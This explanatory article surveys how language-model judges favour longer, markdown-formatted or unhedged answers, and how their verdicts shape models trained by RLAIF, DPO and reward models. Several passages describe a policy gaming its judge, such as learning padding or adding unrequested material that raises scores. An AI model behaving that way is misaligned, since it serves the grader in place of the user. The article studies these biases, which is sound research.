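# Biases of language-model judges toward length, hedging and their own style, and their effect on models trained with them

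## How a model's verdicts become training data

Companies that build language models use other language models to grade them. They prompt a capable model, which researchers call a judge, with a question and an answer, or with two answers to the same question, and ask for a score or a choice. Some verdicts go into rankings of finished models, while others go into training, where they influence the kind of answer the next model learns to give.

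A judge's biases matter beyond a single verdict because its verdicts are used to train models. Researchers have found that judges favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own writing. Judges may also favour cautious, hedged answers, but the evidence conflicts. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to pad its replies or add caveats that users don't want.

Developers train a chat model in stages. They first teach a network to predict text, then fine-tune it on sample conversations, and then adjust it by showing it which answers are better than others. The model being adjusted is called the policy. Developers originally paid people to compare the answers, so the method was named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a model supplies the comparisons or scores instead, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning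 from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, traces the term to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model chose between two answers based on a written principle.

### The judge's task

A short prompt for a judge might run like this:

> Below are a question and two answers. Pick the answer that serves the user better, considering helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. Ignore length. Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

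Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my bathroom?" Answer A is "No. Vinegar is an acid, and acid makes bleach give off chlorine gas, which damages the lungs." Answer B repeats those two sentences and adds a third: "It is therefore best not to combine the two, since the combination produces a gas that is harmful to breathe." The third sentence contains no new information, so a judge that picks B is rewarding padding.

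The prompt is a shortened version of one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of language-model judges. In the full version, the judge gives a brief explanation before its verdict. Both versions instruct the judge to consider depth and level of detail but ignore length, which is hard to separate from them in practice.

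A model can judge pairwise, by choosing between two answers to the same prompt, or pointwise, by scoring a single answer, typically from 1 to 10. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since ten answers make forty-five pairs. Pointwise scores can miss small differences and, as Zheng and colleagues warn, may shift when the judge model changes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which models agreed with people more closely on pairwise choices than on scores.

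Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their places, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order. The Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) did this and averaged the results. It also used the model's probabilities of outputting "1" or "2" instead of a written verdict. This gives a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4, which shows how strongly the model preferred one answer.

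### Three routes from a verdict to a policy

If the judge picks B, the padded answer, the developer stores the question with B marked "chosen" and the other answer marked "rejected". This record is a preference label, and a training set holds many thousands of them.

Most methods that learn from preference labels rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Its assumption is that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

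$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and the soft label of 0.6 against 0.4 corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.4. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

The most direct way to use a judge's verdicts is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced to train a policy on preference labels without reinforcement learning. DPO maximises the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one, where an answer's score is how much more likely the policy is to write it than a frozen copy of the starting model. In the bleach example, training widens the gap between the policy's probabilities for B and A. The policy learns from a fixed set of existing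 answers, so the judge never evaluates new ones. Standard DPO also ignores how strongly the judge preferred the chosen answer, so a narrow verdict counts as much as a decisive one.

A longer route uses a reward model, a network trained on preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. The developer adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones in the way the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Then, during reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score of the policy's own answers, minus a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. The weight on that penalty controls how far the policy can move.

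A reward model trained on many comparisons that padded answers won will also reward padding on questions the judge never evaluated. Its training data includes the outcome of each comparison but not the reason, and length is easy for a network to detect. Developers know about this risk. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes all the rewards in its RLHF stage from a ready-made reward model. In describing that stage, it warns that a higher score does not always mean a better response, and it plots mean response length next to the reward.

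The third route drops both the labels and the reward model. The judge scores each new answer while training runs, a method Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF. The score is the average of the possible ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the judge is split evenly between 7 and 8, the answer gets 7.5. The method then rescales the score to fit between −1 and 1. It is meant to avoid relying on a reward model trained on answers the policy wrote at the start, because the policy's answers look less and less like those as it changes.

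*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also used judge scores as reward. The study sampled eight answers to each question and counted how often all eight received the same score, since the policy learns nothing from a group with identical scores. When the eight answers are about equally good, a judge's slight bias toward length may be the only thing that separates their scores, in which case the policy learns only from that bias.

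In a newer variant, a model writes a checklist, or rubric, for each question, a judge marks which items an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-4o proposed the items and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, marked the answers. Under one rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints, an answer that covers more points has more ways to score. The prompt specifies 7 to 20 items, gives positive items weights of up to 5, caps the penalty for a pitfall at 2, and lists conciseness as optional.

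### When a preference counts as a bias

A judge that prefers the longer of two answers may be right, because longer answers often contain more content that the user may want. The preference is a bias when it departs from a reference for what the verdict should have been. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, therefore means favouring a longer answer more than its added content merits. Whether a preference counts as bias depends on the reference, and researchers commonly use three, all of them imperfect.

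Correctness is the firmest standard. If one answer is right and the other wrong, a judge that picks the wrong one because it is longer or sounds more careful has made an error. But most of what people ask chat models has no answer key, and a key wouldn't settle much of what matters here. Both bleach answers are correct, for example, and whether either needed a safety warning is a question of judgement.

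Human votes can be used to evaluate judges on open-ended questions, and Gu and colleagues treat them as the main standard because judges are meant to replace human annotators. But people have biases too. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies wrote longer answers than the starting model, suspected that this had swayed their human raters, and had to correct for length afterwards. A judge that matches human votes perfectly can therefore share the voters' bias toward long answers. High agreement can also hide a bias. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but the disagreements in the remaining cases, nearly a fifth of the total, could be random or could all favor the same kind of answer.

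Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of training labels, whereas a consistent bias adds up. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. It probably understates the bias in human data, given what happened to the Google raters.

The cheapest way to check a policy trained on one judge's scores is to have a stronger judge grade its outputs. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trained small policies on the scores of one judge each and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. This method catches errors that come from the weaker judge, but not biases that both judges share. One of the training judges in that study, GPT-OSS-20B, came from the same model family as the grader, so the two may share biases.

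### Five things that pass for hedging

People who complain that models "hedge" group together features that have little in common except that they make an answer feel less direct. Each row shows one of these features in an answer to the bleach question and otherwise stays as close to the plain answer as the feature allows.

| Feature | Answer to "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my bathroom?" |
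|---|---|
| None (plain answer) | No. Vinegar is an acid, and acid makes bleach give off chlorine gas, which damages the lungs. |
| Added length | The plain answer, plus: "It is therefore best not to combine the two, since the combination produces a gas that is harmful to breathe." |
| Uncertainty markers | I don't think so. Vinegar is an acid, and I believe acid makes bleach give off chlorine gas, which may damage the lungs. |
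| Disclaimer | The plain answer, plus: "This is general information. Always follow the safety label on the product." |
| Vagueness | Mixing cleaning products can be risky. Some combinations irritate the skin, some harm surfaces, and some clean less well than either product alone. |
| Refusal, ethical | I can't help with combining household chemicals, because someone could get hurt. |
| Refusal, technical | I'm a language model and can't check which products you have, so I'm unable to answer. |

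An uncertainty marker is a phrase such as "I think" that lowers the stated confidence in a claim without changing the claim itself. Papers also call it an epistemic marker, a weakener or a hedge. A disclaimer is a limitation or warning attached to an answer that still addresses the request. Vagueness replaces a few specific claims with many broad ones. Every sentence in the vagueness row is true, but none mentions the chlorine. A refusal declines the request on grounds of harm or norms (ethical) or of the system's limits (technical). "Caution" covers all of these features but not plain added length.

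A judge may well treat disclaimers, vagueness and refusals differently. Gu and colleagues list a "concreteness bias", a preference for answers with numbers, citations and technical terms, and a judge with that bias should mark down a vague answer even if it rewards a disclaimer. In ordinary text, these features are also correlated with length. A disclaimer makes an answer longer, so a judge that seems to favor disclaimers may only favor length, and a refusal is usually short, so a penalty for refusing can look like a penalty for brevity. An experiment has to hold length fixed to separate these effects.

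### How common AI feedback is

The largest developers publish little about their preference data, so the exact share that comes from models is unknown, but open recipes give more detail. According to Lambert, RLAIF has become a default method in the field, and most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now consist of preferences supplied by a model. His examples include the data behind Ai2's Tülu 3. Olmo 3, also from Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, used a cruder method in which the chosen answers came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Training on such pairs rewards whatever distinguishes the larger model's writing, including its style.

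Price explains much of this. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Early results also looked good. In the Google study, human raters preferred the RLAIF policy to the starting model on 71% of summaries, and preferred a policy trained on human labels on 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. NVIDIA still mixes human and model preferences, and Lambert reports that companies often regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

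A large and growing part of what chat models learn about good answers comes from other models' verdicts. Those verdicts could push answers towards padding, caveats or the judge's own style, depending on which of these features judges reward and how much of that bias carries over to the trained models.

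## Controlled tests of length

Testing whether a judge rewards length itself requires two answers that differ only in length. No pair does this exactly, because extra words also repeat, explain or distract. Researchers have used four approximations: repeating a list in other words, collecting answers of different lengths from one model, expanding an answer without adding facts, and cutting a complete answer short. Each changes something besides length, which is one reason the results disagree.

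### Repeating a list in other words

Zheng and colleagues took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that the answer made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer to the original.

GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two. All three judges correctly declared a tie between two identical answers, so their failures depended on the rewording.

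The result dates from 2023, and developers have long since stopped using these judges. It is also weak evidence about milder padding. A judge may penalise an answer for the obvious defect of making every point twice and still favour ordinary longer answers. GPT-4 appears to have done both.

### Answers of different lengths from one model

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) used unedited answers to test for length bias in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They had Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then chose between pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the gap in word count was large enough.

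This design resembles AI-feedback training, where the judge also compares several answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that the longer answers may have been better, so they turned to human labels. In HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people had compared in pairs, the judges mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply and often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues summarised this gap as a score, where zero means that length makes no difference. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 0.428. People in this dataset also leaned towards longer replies, so the judges were exaggerating a human tendency.

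Judges' preference for longer answers can stop growing once the answers are long enough. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, at five target lengths. GPT-4 then judged each answer against its own ordinary answer, which averaged 364 words. Answers of about 146 words won 21% of the comparisons. The win rate rose to 47% at 355 words, 63% at 541 and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913.

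### Why longer answers win

Hu and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $z$ is the answer. $D$ is desirability, the chance that the judge accepts the answer on grounds unrelated to length, such as correctness and consistency. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, estimated using entropy. Longer answers usually carry more information, so the judge prefers them unless the extra words lower their desirability.

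The study varied each part while trying to hold the other constant. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and its win rate fell below the 50% that an unchanged answer would get. Answers that GPT-4 was told to fill with broad, unrelated details also lost heavily, though their entropy was close to that of ordinary answers. To vary information instead, the study asked for brief or comprehensive answers. The brief ones won 16% of comparisons and the comprehensive ones 66%, similar to the 11% and 62% they won with human raters.

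A judge that only counted words would have preferred the triple copy, so the account explains a result that a plain "longer is better" rule does not. It is less helpful for deciding whether the judge was right. Entropy rose with every step in length in the five sets of answers, and entropy cannot separate a fact the user needed from a true statement the user did not want. In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4, as judge, chose an answer several hundred words long, while people chose a much shorter one because the question didn't call for an essay.

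Hu and colleagues suspect that judges acquired their preference for longer answers through RLHF. In 14 public preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones, and all ten reward models they tested scored detailed answers highest and concise answers lowest.

### Adding words without adding facts

In expansion, a second model rewrites an answer to make it longer, under instructions to add no new content. This comes closer to the padding that users complain about. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) used expansion on 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer. GPT-4-Turbo lengthened the worse answer, and the researchers counted how often a judge's verdict stayed the same.

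Padding an answer to make it longer changed between about 2% of verdicts, for GPT-4o, and 12%, for Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba. When the judges repeated the comparison with no edit, 0.1% to 3% of verdicts changed, so the padding had a real but modest effect.

One would expect modest effects from this setup, because the padding had to outweigh a difference in quality that was often obvious. Across the other biases they studied, Ye and colleagues saw larger effects on a dataset where the answers were closer in quality. Their measure also counts any changed verdict, whichever answer gained from it. When they lengthened the answers further, verdicts became less stable, but some judges increasingly favoured the longer answer and others turned against it.

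### Expansion against truncation

A judge that prefers an expanded answer might favor length itself, or it might judge the longer answer to be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated these explanations by giving the same five judges two kinds of pairs.

For the expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions spread evenly over mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. It then wrote a longer version of each answer, meant to add elaboration and no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since neither should be better, the correct verdict is a tie. The score is

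$$b = P(\text{judge picks the longer}) - P(\text{judge picks the shorter})$$

and runs from −1 to +1, with zero for a judge that shows no preference. For the truncation pairs, Soumik took 25 comprehensive answers averaging 485 words and cut each one at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer really is better.

The study makes three predictions. A judge that rewards length regardless of quality should score above zero on expansion and choose the complete answer nearly every time on truncation. A judge that rewards completeness but not filler should also choose the complete answer nearly every time on truncation, but score zero or below on expansion. A judge that rewards neither length nor completeness should score zero on expansion and choose the complete answer about half the time on truncation.

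| Judge | Expansion score, plain prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step reasoning | Expansion score, combined procedure | Complete answer chosen, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

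Under the plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was close to neutral, so Soumik describes these two as sensitive to quality. The more capable Gemini model had a larger bias than the other Gemini model, so a more capable judge is not necessarily less biased towards length.

A judge that only counted words would pass every truncation pair, so the high truncation scores don't support Soumik's further argument that the preferences on expansion pairs reflect more than a preference for length. The scores rule out only indifference. Llama's three misses out of 25 are better evidence that it was doing something other than counting words.

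Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one across the 50 pairs. Chance can produce that margin in a sample this small unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties, but it is unlikely to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's margin of 20 pairs or Llama's of 22. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored every verdict by actual length, so in those 16 the longer answer was the one without the padding. An earlier analysis confused an answer's length with its position, and the paper still reports in one sentence that every judge disliked the expansions, which the corrected scores contradict.

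### Prompts and procedures meant to reduce the bias

To reduce length bias, Soumik asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict. This raised the expansion scores of four judges and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. The combined procedure added a rubric with five criteria and had judges compare each pair in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The same four judges again scored higher than under the plain prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from +0.40 to +0.32, a difference of four pairs. Reversing the order alone changed scores by at most 0.16. Soumik concludes that no method in the study reduced length bias across all the judges.

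The rubric may be part of the reason, because two of its criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, favour longer answers, much as the reward checklists do. But the rubric can't explain why step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect without it. Perhaps a judge that writes out an analysis finds more to list in the longer answer.

Both changes also made some judges agree with people more often. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of human-judged comparisons, the combined procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. A developer who chooses a judging prompt by its agreement with people could therefore pick one that increases the bias toward length.

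Reasoning did reduce length bias in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested small Qwen 3 models, which can either answer at once or generate a reasoning trace first, on pairs where the better answer was verifiable and another model had lengthened the rejected one. The 4-billion-parameter model's consistency was 74% without reasoning and 83% with it. The bias was much worse on hard chat questions, where consistency without reasoning was 59%, than on reasoning problems, where it was 88%.

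The two studies probably disagree because they give the judge different tasks. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, one answer is wrong, and a judge that works through the problem can find the error despite the padding. The answers in each of Soumik's expansion pairs are equivalent, so extra reasoning can only produce reasons for preferring one of them. The studies also used different models, and nobody has run both tests on the same judge. If the difference in tasks is the cause, reasoning will help least on the open-ended questions that make up much of a chat model's preference data.

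Hu and colleagues avoided asking the judge to correct itself by comparing each answer with a reference of similar length. GPT-4's win rates then came within about one percentage point of the human ones, compared with gaps of three to five points when the reference did not vary with the answer's length. This method suits rankings of finished models but is harder to apply to training pairs, since keeping only answers of equal length would discard every case in which the shorter answer wins because it is short. Ye and colleagues had models inspect judging prompts for signs of bias, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 correctly identified verbosity in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The experiment did not test whether looking for bias would improve the models' verdicts.

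Formatting complicates all of these tests. Four of Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) to plain prose when the content was identical, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of the pairs. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this bias in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not their length bias. Chat models often add headings when asked to elaborate, so a researcher who uses one to lengthen an answer has to check that the layout has not changed too.

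### Whether newer judges have outgrown it

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the most optimistic evidence in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in early 2026. For each judge, they measured the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, which is practically zero. They contrast this with the much larger effects that earlier studies reported.

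All five of Soumik's judges are in the same group of 21. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 on expansion pairs but has a correlation of 0.0011 here, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 but has a correlation of 0.0025. The models are the same, so the difference must come from the tests, and the low correlations don't show that newer models have lost the bias.

MT-Bench pairs are natural answers from different models, which differ in accuracy, tone and much else, and these differences can hide a length preference that decides close calls. A near-zero correlation is still surprising, because these judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference, and people tend to favour longer answers in the other datasets described above. Even an unbiased judge that shared this preference would show some positive correlation. The near-zero figures may mean that the measure is insensitive,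 and Norman and colleagues limit the finding to their group of judges and a single pairwise rubric.

*AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers for length bias, using only pairs that people had rated as ties. Every model significantly preferred the longer answer. The judges' ranking of the competing systems still correlated with the human ranking at above 0.9, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour particular systems.

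The effect of length reverses in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) made solutions to grade-school mathematics problems two or three times longer without changing the final answer, then measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. The correct solution was the shorter one in half of the test and the longer one in the other half, so a model with no length bias should do equally well on both.

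An older model built on DeBERTa, a small text-classification network, scored 84% when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four models built on Qwen and Llama did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was verbose (56% to 71%). After a correction intended to remove the length signal, DeBERTa fell to about 46% in both cases, slightly worse than guessing, so its higher score on verbose solutions had come from length alone. The same correction raised the weakest of the other four from 56% to 76% when the correct solution was verbose and barely changed its score when it was concise. Mathematics may be a special case, since each extra step gives a grader another chance to find an error.

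The size and direction of the bias now depend on the model and the task. Some judges from 2024 and 2025 still clearly favour padding, others are close to neutral, and several reward models penalise it in mathematics. The question is open for judges from 2026, because the only study covered here that tested them, by Norman and colleagues, did not edit the answers.

### From edited pairs to a policy's answers

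If a judge's verdict changes when a researcher edits only one answer in a pair, the edit caused the change, but the result may hold only for that kind of edit. Soumik warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the filler in the expansion pairs, and that filler written by people may have different effects. A policy may also pad in other ways, such as restating the question, giving a third example or ending with a summary. GPT-4 rewarded detail but not triple copies, so a judge's reaction to one kind of padding doesn't reliably predict its reaction to another.

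An expansion score does not measure how often the bias decides a training label. The +0.44 for Llama applies to pairs that differ only in filler, and the frequency of pairs of nearly equal quality depends on how varied a policy's answers are. Such pairs are probably more common in training than in rankings, because the competing answers in training come from the same model.

The larger gap between these tests and training is that the researcher chooses the edit once, while a policy keeps adapting to the judge's scores. It will drop the kinds of padding that lower its score and keep the kinds that raise it. Even if a judge passed every test of filler, a policy could therefore learn to write longer answers for it by adding true, relevant material that nobody requested. Claude Sonnet 4's mild preference against Gemini's filler is weak evidence about how it would judge an answer to the bleach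 question that also described four other dangerous mixtures.

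## Controlled tests of uncertainty markers and vagueness

In most controlled tests, language-model judges penalize expressions of uncertainty, which is evidence against blaming them for the hedging that users complain about in chat models. When researchers add "I'm not sure, but" to a correct answer, judges tend to score it lower, and some mark it wrong. Yet judges also choose broad, noncommittal answers over specific ones that people prefer.

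Both findings come from counterfactual pairs, meaning two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Uncertainty markers change how sure an answer sounds, while vagueness changes what it claims, often without making it sound less confident.

### What a marker should cost

A lower score for a hedged answer isn't automatically a bias. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol is better served by "78 °C" than by "I think it's 78 °C", provided the number is right. *One Bias After Another*, which also tested reward models on padded mathematics solutions, proposes a ranking that a fair grader should follow when it can tell right answers from wrong ones:

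$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $r$ is the score, $C$ a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ an added uncertainty marker. A plain wrong answer ranks last because it comes without a warning to the reader. By this standard, a judge may prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, but it errs when it prefers a plain wrong answer to a hedged answer, even a wrong one.

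If a judge scores plain correct answers above hedged correct ones, a policy can gain from hedging only if the judge also scores hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones. Suppose a judge gives 10 points to a plain correct answer, 8 to a hedged correct one, 3 to a hedged wrong one and 0 to a plain wrong one. A policy that is right with probability $p$ averages $10p$ points when it answers plainly and $8p + 3(1-p)$ when it hedges, so hedging scores higher whenever $p$ is below 0.6. If the judge instead scored the hedged wrong answer below the plain wrong one, hedging would lower the average score however unsure the policy was.

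### Short answers with a known key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark of answers with added markers. Its question-answering part has 2,000 items, each containing a question, a reference answer, and a reply from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already labeled right or wrong. GPT-4o inserted a marker into each reply without changing its content, and the researchers corrected about 2% of the results by hand. The judge saw the reference answer and one reply, and said whether the reply was correct.

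The instruction-following part has 823 items. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect output for each instruction, and the judge had to pick the correct one without a reference answer. Either output could contain an uncertainty marker, a certainty marker such as "I am confident", or no marker. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Accepts GPT-4's correct answer: plain | The same, with uncertainty marker | Picks the correct output of two: no markers | The same, marker on correct output | The same, marker on incorrect output |
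|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

All five judges penalised markers in both parts. The original analysis describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured markers on the question-answering items, but that judge's figures for correct and incorrect replies appear to be swapped in the main results table. The figures above combine the separate results for the benchmark's two question sets, where GPT-4-turbo marks down hedged correct answers like the other judges.

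Uncertainty markers also made judges stricter with wrong answers. They raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong replies from 46.8% to 87.2%, but only because they made it more likely to answer "incorrect" whatever the reply said. Phrases of certainty also lowered accuracy on correct answers, by about five points with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with GPT-4o. The judges rated plain statements most favorably.

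A judge's general ability poorly predicts how it will treat markers such as "I'm not sure". The researchers conclude that more capable judges resist markers better, which holds for the instruction pairs. But on GPT-4's correct replies, GPT-4o lost 19 points while Llama-3-70B lost three.

Some of the penalty may come from the choice of markers. EMBER took the 20 uncertainty phrases that language models use most and sampled them by frequency. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up 10.3% of the sample, "seems unlikely" 6.7% and "I don't know" 4.4%. These three phrases, over a fifth of the sample, do more than lower confidence. A reply that opens with "I don't know" and then names the answer contradicts itself, and "seems unlikely" can cast doubt on the claim the reply is making. A strict grader could reject such replies without being biased against hedging.

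People did not reject replies with uncertainty markers. The researchers gave nine English speakers the same task on 100 items, with three people grading each version of the replies. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain replies, 87.3% on replies with phrases of certainty, and 87.0% on replies with uncertainty markers. The sample is too small to rule out a human penalty of three points, like Llama-3-70B's, but it would have revealed one of 19 points. The graders also had the reference in front of them and instructions to compare against it, which makes a marker easy to ignore.

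When asked to reason step by step before judging, Llama-3-70B penalized GPT-4's correct replies more (13.6 points, up from 3.0) but instruction pairs less (7.7, down from 16.5). This resembles the results for length, where reasoning helped when there was an error to find but not when the answers were equivalent. Warning the judge in the prompt that markers might be misleading barely changed either penalty.

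Llama-3-70B's verdicts shifted most when the researchers dropped the requirement that exactly one answer be correct. The judge preferred GPT-4o's reply to the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added uncertainty markers to GPT-4o's replies alone, without changing their content, that share fell to 22.8%. Many of these pairs were presumably close in quality, so an uncertainty marker could change the verdict.

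### A penalty that vanished and one that stayed

Small choices in test design can create or remove a penalty for hedging. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) built a benchmark called PolyJudge-Uncertain from 320 short factual questions, each written in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Each version has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in a plain and a hedged form, for a total of 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, and its prompt always included the reference answer.

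Datta and Baitalik's pilot seemed to confirm EMBER. The judge accepted 19 of 20 plain correct answers (95%) and only 12 of 20 hedged ones (60%). But the pilot had 80 items built from five questions, and the gap amounts to seven answers. When they read the errors, they also found that some of the templates, the fixed sentences into which they inserted each answer, were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. The judge may have rejected hedged answers because it misread these sentences, not because they expressed doubt.

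They rewrote the templates as simple single sentences, added automatic checks, and expanded the question set to its final size. The penalty for hedging then disappeared, with the judge accepting 99.84% of plain correct answers and 99.92% of hedged ones. Because they repaired the templates and added questions at the same time, the study doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Pairwise judging gave a very different result:

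| Pair (1,280 of each) | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct against plain incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge could declare a tie, and did so for most pairs in which both answers were wrong. When both were right, it almost always chose the unhedged one. But an unhedged wrong answer beat a hedged correct one only twice, so Datta and Baitalik describe assertiveness as a tie-breaker.

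The pointwise and pairwise results are compatible. A marker changes a yes-or-no verdict only if it moves an answer across the threshold between correct and incorrect, and on questions this easy every correct answer is far from that threshold. A pairwise comparison has no such threshold, so a slight preference that leaves pointwise scores unchanged can decide nearly every comparison. In training, where two answers from one policy are often equally correct, pairwise judging would repeatedly favor the less hedged one.

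The reference answer probably strengthens the preference for plain answers. A reference for a factual question is a short, unqualified statement, so the plain answer matches it in form as well as content, while the hedged answer adds words. The reference also confirms that the hedged answer is right, so "I think" looks like a small defect. Datta and Baitalik therefore limit their claim to short factual answers judged against a reference. They tested one judge with one prompt and had no human graders, and the four language versions of a question are not independent evidence.

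GPT-4o-mini grades almost fairly on this benchmark. By the ranking above, preferring plain correct answers to hedged correct ones is not an error. Among wrong answers, the judge preferred plain ones to hedged ones by 116 to 30, which is an error because the warning should have counted in the hedged answer's favour, but it called ties in 89% of those pairs.

### Judging without a reference answer

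The penalty for uncertainty markers persists when there is no reference answer. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, which score answers without a reference, on multiple-choice questions from four sets that cover arithmetic, academic subjects and general knowledge. It compared "The answer is X" with the same sentence preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model was accurate if it scored the correct answer above an incorrect one.

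Adding the uncertainty marker to the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The older DeBERTa model lost 9.4 points, and the four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6. On the arithmetic questions, the newest Llama-based model in the group scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong answer only 26.5% of the time.

When both versions of an answer are wrong, a fair grader would prefer the hedged one. On arithmetic, the four newer models did so in 0.7% to 5.6% of cases. The penalty for hedging was weaker on a set of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong options, where one of the newer models preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

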